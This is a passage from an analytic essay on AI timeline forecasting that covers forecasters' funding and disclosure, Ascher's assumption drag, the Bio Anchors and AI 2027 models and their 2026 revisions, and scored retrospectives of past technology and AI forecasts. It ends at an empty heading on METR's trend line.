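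More often, sponsors influenced the field by choosing which work continued. Andersson describes how the Ford Foundation backed Futuribles, a French project on the future run by the political writer Bertrand de Jouvenel, as a liberal alternative to Marxist long-term planning. De Jouvenel became more interested in the philosophy of prediction, and foundation officials complained that he had strayed from the strategic goal. The foundation did not renew the grant when it ended in 1967, though declining American interest in France after it left NATO's military command may also have been a reason. In the late 1960s, critics of the field, led by the journalist Robert Jungk and the peace researcher Johan Galtung, claimed that governments, armed forces and large companies had paid for at least four-fifths of all work on the future. They were campaigning against those sponsors, so the figure may be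 rough, but Andersson's account of who founded and funded the field supports their general point.

Today's AI forecasters get most of their funding from philanthropists worried about AI risk, and a smaller share from AI companies. These sponsors want different policies, but a forecast of rapid progress suits both because it makes the danger look urgent to the philanthropists and the investment look sound to the companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Some people move between forecasting and organizations with a stake in the forecasts. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and three researchers left Epoch AI in 2025 to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

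Disclosure of financial ties has been uneven. The 1967 *Daedalus* preface acknowledged funding from the Carnegie Corporation, and RAND papers carried a notice that the views were not those of its sponsors. Epoch AI introduced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public that December, on the day OpenAI announced a record score. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that it should have bargained harder for openness. Alexander, by contrast, discloses in his post on Plan A that he recently recommended grants to groups building the inspection technology the plan relies on.

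Disclosure alerts readers to possible bias, but they must still check the work for it. A forecaster's willingness to publish unwelcome results is some evidence against bias. In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, a result unwelcome to AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose main funder treats advanced AI as a serious threat, published the superforecasters' very low estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

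## Assumptions inside forecasting models

A forecaster with no stake in the answer can still be badly wrong if one of the numbers behind the forecast is out of date. In *Forecasting*, Ascher (1978) compared fifty years of expert forecasts of American population, economic growth, energy, transport and technology with what followed, and found that this problem was common.

### Ascher's finding

Ascher separated a forecast's method from its core assumptions, the forecaster's basic beliefs about the conditions in which a trend will develop, such as how many children families will want or whether oil will stay cheap. He concluded that core assumptions largely determine accuracy. When they were right, a simple extrapolation did about as well as an elaborate computer model, and no method made up for wrong ones.

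His evidence came from comparing forecasts of the same quantity for the same year, made at different times and by different methods. Elaborate methods showed no consistent advantage. The best predictor of a forecast's accuracy was how recent it was. That is partly to be expected, because a later forecast covers a shorter period, and the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the shorter period from that of fresher assumptions.

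Population forecasts show the effect of assumptions more directly. Demographers in the 1940s counted the people of each age, applied death rates to estimate how many would survive the next few years, applied birth rates to the women, and repeated the steps. The arithmetic is nearly exact, so most of the uncertainty lies in future birth rates. In the mid-1930s, American women were having children at a rate of little more than two each. The Census Bureau's 1947 forecasts treated the rise in births since then as temporary. The middle forecast had the population peaking at about 165 million around 1990, but the population passed that number in 1955.

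The U.S. birth rate reached nearly 3.8 children per woman in 1957. Forecasters raised their assumptions, then kept them high for too long. The lowest of the Census Bureau's four 1967 projections assumed 2.45 children per woman, but the rate fell to about 2.0 by 1972.

A much cruder method did better for a while. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to past US censuses, using no information about births. Their curve gave 149 million for 1950, when the census counted 151 million. But the curve levelled off at 197 million, and the US population passed that in 1967.

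Ascher called the reliance on old assumptions "assumption drag" and traced it to the way forecasters work. Modellers often take assumptions from specialists in other fields, whose published figures are already some years old. Nobody can tell at once whether a departure from the trend will last. Studies also stay in use because they are expensive to replace. Makridakis (1981), in *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy*, similarly complained that statisticians tend to forget, or fail to say, that their methods assume the pattern in the data will persist.

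### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. One estimate starts from the human brain. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in the billion seconds it takes to reach the age of thirty. Another anchor counts the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. Cotra took a weighted average of several.
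2. Reduce that requirement each year as better algorithms get more out of the same compute.
3. Estimate how fast the price of compute will fall.
4. Estimate how much developers will be willing to spend on one training run.

Transformative AI becomes likely when developers can afford the compute it requires. Steps 2 to 4 together give the growth of effective compute, which is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

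Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks for the mistake using a 2025 review by John Crox. Crox compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which were similar to the original's, with later data from Epoch AI. Both forecasts were close on spending and the price of compute. But they assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the figure was about 200% in Epoch's data.

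The effect of that one number is easy to calculate. In the model, training compute has to grow by about twelve factors of ten from GPT-3's level to reach the requirement. The table is based on constant growth, whereas Cotra assumed that spending growth would slow in later decades, so her dates were later.

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
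| As forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| As forecast, but with algorithms improving 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All of Epoch's figures | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithms removes more than eight of the ten years. The choice of anchor, which drew most of the debate, matters much less. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain planning over hours or days, barely changes the model's estimates.

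Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images halved every 16 months. She used a longer halving time of about two and a half years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than on general ability. She also wrote that she had done "very little research" on this and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Later work found that progress is fastest on tasks that are still hard, and by 2020 matching AlexNet was easy.

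*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved Cotra's even chance of transformative AI a decade earlier, to about 2040, and gave a 15% chance by 2030. Her main reasons were a lower bar for "transformative", the possibility of training systems on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that none of the roughly five changes she listed simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. One reader asked at the time whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since Jaime Sevilla had suggested it was nearer one. If the commenter is right, the update left the assumption that had caused most of the error, the rate of algorithmic progress, much the same.

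Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much a machine needs, because engineers will not build the machine the way evolution built the brain. He expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, probably well before 2050, because so many people were looking for one.

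Defenders of the report replied that it used biology to set bounds, not to pinpoint a date. If existing methods would work with enough compute, the date when developers can afford that much is a rough upper limit, because a better method could only bring it forward. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it doesn't support treating 2052 as a median, as most readers did.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more compute and better algorithms, as Cotra expected, and that Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, is comparing one forecast with others. He also helped write *AI 2027*. The evidence against the 30% figure doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives, because Epoch measured the rate directly.

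The report did let readers change its inputs, and it included warnings about which were shaky. But it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified the reason before the outcome was clear. The model used single fixed values for important inputs, including algorithmic efficiency, so its final range left out the uncertainty about them.

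### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI Futures Project's first timelines model, published with *AI 2027*, used METR's time horizon instead of comparisons with the brain. The simpler version uses three numbers: the present horizon, the time it takes to double, and the horizon at which an AI could replace a company's programmers. It also assumes a shape for the curve, and this assumption matters most. The team gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

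If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

D·(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, this approaches 10D and never exceeds it. The next table starts from a one-hour horizon that doubles in four months.

| Doublings | Horizon | Time if every doubling takes 4 months | Time if each is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 hours | 40 months | 26 months |
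| 20 | about 1 million hours | 80 months | 35 months |
| 30 | about 1 billion hours | 120 months | 38 months |

The second horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This limit depends only on D, so starting from a one-second horizon gives the same 40 months. The measured level of AI ability, which METR estimates, therefore has no effect on the date.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, made this curve a main target. The writer, a computational physicist who publishes under that name, objected that the team had given little justification for it and no uncertainty about the 10%, although the answer depends heavily on both. Run backwards, the curve also fits METR's earlier measurements badly. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, its writer had already set the chance of such growth to about zero when trying out the code, because it looked suspicious.

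The team argues for this kind of curve on the grounds that an AI able to do anything a person can, at any length, would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, growth in the horizon must eventually outrun any exponential. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend, or that each doubling will be 10% faster rather than 2%.

Eli Lifland, who led the modelling, checked titotal's article for errors before it was published. In June 2025 he released a revised model, which titotal said addressed some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland still thought the model was the "least bad" available, and argued that publishing it let others examine and criticize the reasoning. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes many of the remaining disagreements to different views on how closely a model must match past data, and argues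 that titotal's standard is sometimes too strict.

Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he hadn't found. He later wrote that 2030 looked closer to right.

### Three revisions in 2026

In December 2025 the team replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research from inputs such as compute, the number of human researchers and the quality of their judgement. It still used METR's horizon to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers. METR's Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the model. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he reported that one of them, which sets how much easier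 or harder each doubling of the horizon gets, could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research in 2032. But he took most of its values from other timelines models and from asking people, so its broad agreement with the larger model is not independent confirmation. He also doubted that anyone could back-test it, because AI had automated little research before 2025.

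By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both had lowered their estimates of the time horizon's present doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs, from three years of work to one.

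The table uses a simple exponential to show the rough effect of each change. It starts from an 80% horizon of two hours, about what METR's usual ratio implies for Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 64 months |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 55 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 46 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 40 months |

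The faster doubling shortens the forecast by 18 months, and the lower requirement alone shortens it by 9. METR's data support the first change, but the second is a judgement that Kokotajlo justified by citing the "impressiveness" of Opus 4.6. That model had also raised the latest measurement and helped shorten the doubling time. It therefore influenced the forecast in three ways, even though METR's estimate of its horizon was very imprecise.

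In August the team stopped relying on the horizon alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the bend in the curve. The team added the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and gave uplift the most weight.

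In the simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that marks an automated coder and d is the doubling time, the wait is

d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo used a starting uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months and a date of May 2028. Starting instead from about 4, which Anthropic staff had estimated as their own uplift, gives September 2027. Starting from 1.04, the low end of a METR study, gives spring 2030. The target is clearer for uplift than for the time horizon, but the starting value is uncertain enough to move the date by two and a half years.

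The three measures gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence, though he had chosen the parameter values for all three himself. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's result before setting his uplift figures.

The third revision came in November, five days after METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

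They reran the old model and kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. In those simulations, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", a later milestone than the automated coder, was February 2027. Adding an estimate of the speed-up in May made the date later, and simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They all now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

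When an observation falls in a model's 4% tail, an event that is unlikely under the model may be happening, or the model may be wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match the observation assumes the model is right. The team also looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion, so the February date comes from a model that its makers think went wrong somewhere.

### Does revising often cure the problem?

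| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These are dates for the automated coder. The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, which the team had not previously made clear, so the last step is not a like-for-like comparison.

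Frequent revision clearly helped the team change its assumptions quickly. In April it still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, but by August it had moved most of the weight elsewhere. The Census Bureau took much longer to give up an assumed birth rate. A scenario is harder to revise. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) reports that the story's overall pace roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. His median moved to 2028 before they finished. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they kept 2027, still his most likely year, partly because it "would be annoying to change".

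If a forecaster takes in all the evidence each time, the next revision should be about as likely to move the forecast later as earlier. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is slow to take in evidence that was already available. All three of Kokotajlo's revisions in 2026 moved earlier, but three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. His forecasts had also moved later during 2025. This looks more like following the latest data than keeping an old assumption.

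TheZvi takes the opposite view in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November blog post that calls many of that month's revisions overdue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi also notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. However, forecasters had good reason to discount a company's claims about its own product. This is a new form of Ascher's difficulty, since the data that would show a change early are also the least trustworthy.

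Revision also can't correct an error that every forecaster shares. METR's horizons underlie the original AI 2027 model, the project's April update and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The Redwood piece extended a 170-day doubling time to month-long tasks and arrived at a date about four years away. Naam observes that other famous charts of a coming take-off often use the same data. By the formula for correlated errors given earlier, if the errors of three forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, their average is typically 93% as wrong as any one of them, compared with 58% if the errors were independent.

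The uplift figures and the November report have reduced the dependence on METR's task suite, but they come largely from one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders could recalculate METR's time horizons from public data, as Nguyen and Fithian did, but they can't check the redacted evidence, and any error in it would pass into every forecast that relies on the report.

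There is no new data on some core assumptions. Lifland and his colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to match top experts at nearly all mental work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that their model treats the step from superhuman AI research to such a system as one more milestone of the same kind. People who expect a long wait usually dispute that step, because other fields may need data that AI researchers can't generate on their own computers. METR's report measures the speed of Anthropic's AI research, so it gives neither side a reason to change its view.

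## Checking forecasts against what happened

Ascher compared forecasts with what followed and found that outdated assumptions made them less accurate. Few people in Cold War technology forecasting made such comparisons, and most of the available scores come from people who checked the forecasts decades later. The share of forecasts judged correct ranges from 14% to 89% across studies, and much of that difference comes from how the checkers scored them.

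### Scores for the older forecasts

In 1976 the historian George Wise examined more than 1,500 predictions about technology that Americans had published between 1890 and 1940. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field made none. Predictions of new technologies were more accurate than predictions of their effects.

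Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* is easier to check because it lists 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% of the items met this standard. Business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best-rated items, and human hibernation was among the worst.

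Albright's rule was strict. If seven judges gave an item a 2 ("Okay") and the eighth gave it a 3 ("Not Yet"), the average was 2.125 and the item failed. But he published in 2002, so the forecasts had a little longer to come true than Kahn and Wiener had allowed.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, accepted these ratings and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also separately listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with chances that work out to between 17% and 83%, so they presumably put everything on the main list above 83%. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident, though he noted that they also disclaimed in the book any attempt to predict particular aspects of the future.

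The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of 100 items, of which 45 come true, scores 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and gave every item 50% would score 0.25.

Military forecasts from the 1990s did much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about technology in 2020 from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, each only in fields they knew. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested and qualified a working system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. Judges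 could give partial credit.

The average score was 0.76. The paper also gives two more generous measures. Of the 81 items, 66 (81%) received at least half credit, and 72 (89%) pointed to a line of research that was still active and had made significant progress. A stricter count, used only in a statistical test, requires more than half credit, which 59 items (73%) received.

Kott and Perconti also summarise two studies relevant to long-range forecasting. In 1981 a Delphi panel on mental health care predicted that nine developments would happen within thirty years and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the eighteen predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence that Delphi works over decades. In 2013 Fye and colleagues found that 14% of technology forecasts made for 11 or more years ahead were right, compared with 38–39%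 of shorter-range ones.

| Checker | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | More than 1,500 from 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or in progress | Under half |
| Albright | 100 from 1967, for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 from 1981, for 2011 | Happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead | Arrived close to the forecast year | 14% |
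| Kott and Perconti | 81 from the 1990s, for 2020 | Existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### How the rule sets the score

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. A 1996 forecast of an invention in 2020 would fail this rule if the invention appeared in 1999, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success. Their looser rule is enough for a general who wants to know whether a weapon will exist. A planner who has to decide when to start paying for the weapon needs the stricter rule, because it tests the date.

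None of these scores accounts for how hard the forecasts were. One item on Kott and Perconti's list, from 1996, is that a cruise missile will be stealthy, but the US Air Force had begun receiving one, the AGM-129, in 1990. A list with many items like this would score well even if its writers had no foresight. A fair test would compare the forecasters with informed people of the time who answered the same questions, but hardly anyone collected such answers.

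The list also includes both sides of some disagreements. One source expected a combat aircraft to carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Sources split the same way over electromagnetic guns. About half of these paired forecasts would be right whatever happened. The average therefore describes the whole collection, but a planner in 1996 would have had to pick one forecaster to follow.

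Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, and rewrote "it is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" as "X will be available". Leaving out vague items probably raises the score, and removing caveats probably lowers it. They also acknowledge, as a "far more profound" limitation, that nobody counted the technologies that arrived but that none of the five sources had predicted. An army can lose a war to a weapon it didn't foresee, so in military forecasting these omissions matter as much as false predictions.

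The judges had an interest in the result as well. They worked for the Army, and Kott and Perconti ran its research laboratory, which funds long-term projects like those the forecasts described. The 89% figure partly measures whether research funding for an area continued.

Even with these problems, the evidence suggests that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. Forecasts about sensing, communication and command had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles. Albright had found accuracy of about 80% for computing and communications and less than about 50% for everything else. He suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see steady trends in the cost and power of computers. That is a reason to expect trend extrapolation to work better for AI than it did for aircraft.

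### The 1964 RAND forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a careful score for Gordon and Helmer's panels alone. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned from Bryce Space and Technology, came closest. It pooled the RAND report with *The Year 2000* and 14 other documents and applied the 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts, found 761 specific enough to assess, and could verify the outcomes of 435.

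On that sample, forecasts from trend analysis were more accurate than those from expert opinion, and forecasts of the economy were the least accurate. Every method beat uninformed guessing. Longer-range forecasts were no less accurate than ten-year ones, which contradicts the common view that accuracy falls steadily the further ahead one forecasts. But the team left out 43% of the assessable forecasts, some because it ran out of time and others because it couldn't establish what had happened. Forecasts were easier to verify for subjects with good official statistics, so the sample may favour subjects that were also easier to forecast.

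RAND's own retrospective, by Bauman, is much looser and does not compare dates. Bauman counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the predictions that came true, and control of gravity and ageing among the misses. Predicting oral contraceptives needed little foresight, because American women had been able to buy the pill since 1960, four years before the forecast.

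The science panel's median date for automated language translators was 1972, eight years ahead, so under the 30% rule the forecast was correct if they arrived within about two and a half years of that date. The US Air Force began using a program called Systran to translate Russian in 1970. The panel was right if a rough but usable translation is enough, but wrong by decades if the program had to translate about as well as a person.

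The automation panel's median forecast for a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test was 1990. The rule allows an error of 26 × 0.3, or about eight years either way, but no program could do this by 1998. The forecast can be marked as a failure because the organisers had worked hard to define the event clearly, whereas the vaguer forecast about translators can still pass.

### Futurists and their admirers

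People can only check forecasts that somebody kept, and they are more likely to keep the ones that turned out well. In 2014, newspapers celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about life fifty years later, but few editors would have looked them up if they had been wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this by asking a research firm called Arb to look for every prediction in the non-fiction of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He describes the work on his blog, Cold Takes, and judges the writers' record favourably. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of what the three had written. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky didn't always agree with Arb's scores, but he thought the predictions marked "correct" at least looked impressive.

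Old forecasts are hard to score when their wording is ambiguous. In 1950 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, cash on delivery. He may have meant that ordinary people would soon buy tickets, which is false, or that the trip was possible for anyone who would pay for it, which is at least arguable.

The software engineer Dan Luu is far less impressed by futurists. He graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists who had made enough old, definite predictions. Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates exponential growth in computing to most of human life, had reportedly been right 86% of the time. That figure counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the list of predictions cited for that claim and found 7% of them correct.

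A gap that large must come mostly from how each side graded the forecasts, since both could look up the same facts. Luu accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up". In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 he expected to reach this threshold in 2029, 18 years later than he had first forecast. Luu finds the same rounding up among longtermists, people who, like Karnofsky, give great weight to the distant future.

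Luu graded the predictions alone, and he picked the more successful forecasters for comparison from memory, which he admits could bias the result. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's extreme predictions. Caplan's score shows again that accuracy alone is a poor measure, because a person can be right every time by forecasting only that nothing remarkable will happen.

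### Earlier forecasts of AI

In AI, the forecasts that people remember tend to be the failures. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources and found that the excitement of 1956–1973 was real but that some famous examples exaggerate it. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that needed flexibility. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky said that the quotation was invented, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

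Other forecasts were as optimistic as their reputation suggests. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date 16 years later and expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

Donald Michie's survey is easier to check because he asked everyone the same question. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of the respondents expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% expected them within 20 to 50. No such machine existed when the fifty years ended in 2022, so nearly three in five respondents were too optimistic. The other 42% were right to say more than fifty years, but their answer had no upper limit, so any later date would fit it.

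In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 AI predictions made since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date. The dates most often fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of past predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts have little chance to become skilled at this task, since hardly anyone sees the outcome of one AI forecast before making the next. The sample limits how far these findings generalise. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one such collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people questioned by one interviewer in 2011–12.

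### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) is the most detailed grading of any AI forecast so far. It estimates how fast the world is moving compared with the scenario in the group's own forecast, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the forecast was published. OpenAI, worth $300 billion at publication, reached $500 billion in October. The increase took six months instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

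Across the 15 measurable predictions, the team put the overall pace at about 65%, with a range of 58–66%. Seven of the predictions concerned compute, so the team first averaged within each category to stop compute from dominating. Without this step, the average was 75% and the median 84%.

Individual results varied widely. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, were forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the forecast pace when measured against a typical run of the forecasting model, but at 0.66 times when measured against the published curve. The two figures differ because the team had published a chart with an error in it.

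In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as a summary. But the team had dropped the older predictions about benchmarks and compute, including the disappointing SWE-bench one, so the two estimates aren't comparable. The team also reported some clear failures. For example, the scenario had China's government consolidating its AI companies by mid-2026, but the team found no sign of this. Its biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI.

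Forecasters can be too lenient when they grade their own work, and this shows most in the verbal predictions. In the scenario, advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025 stress the term "personal assistant", with users ordering a burrito. The team marked this as seemingly correct because OpenAI's launch page showed an agent booking a trip. It was stricter elsewhere, noting that one passage was already true at publication and "an easy one". It also said that the race between companies was closer than predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine.

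The February score for how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17%. Replying to an outside review on the blog Second Thoughts, the grading team explained that the score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025. The score therefore reflects errors about both the starting point and the rate of progress.

The team uses the pace to adjust its dates. In the story, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would take 21/0.65, or 32 months, moving it to late 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, moving it to the summer of 2027. This calculation assumes that the world will stay on the scenario's path, only more slowly. So far, however, the team has graded only the part of the story that extends existing trends, and a good score for 2025 is little evidence for the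 sharp acceleration that follows. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* adds that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about whether AI systems are safely aligned until something goes wrong.

### Forecasts for a year or two ahead

The Forecasting Research Institute checks its LEAP panel's forecasts against benchmark results. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on an earlier set of problems. Those problems may not be equally difficult, so the result did not strictly settle the panel's question, but the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

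Forecasts for 2025 in a different survey were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecasts close on most benchmarks, though 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue.

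Researchers' longer forecasts have also missed in both directions. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, such as writing a high school history essay. The experts had dated six too early and six too late. Of the milestones they had been 90% sure would happen by then, only beating people at the video game Angry Birds had not. That is a good record for dates up to seven years ahead, but the check could cover only milestones that had already happened or whose forecast dates had passed. The forecast date for the survey's most quoted question, about machines outperforming people at everything, was still decades away.

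By July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for "weakly general AI" had moved from April 2027 to August 2028. A median can move later without anyone changing their mind, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters decided they had been too optimistic. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the event happens before July 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 60% by August 2028. If it hasn't happened by July 2026, the first 20% is ruled out. The new median is the date when the original forecast reached 60% (the lost 20% plus half of the remaining 80%), which is August 2028.

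The question's resolution criteria may also matter. They require a single system to pass a strict Turing test, do well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Language models met some of these conditions years ago, but someone still has to build one system that meets them all and test it. A later median can therefore reflect doubts about whether anyone will do so.

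### Checking METR's trend line

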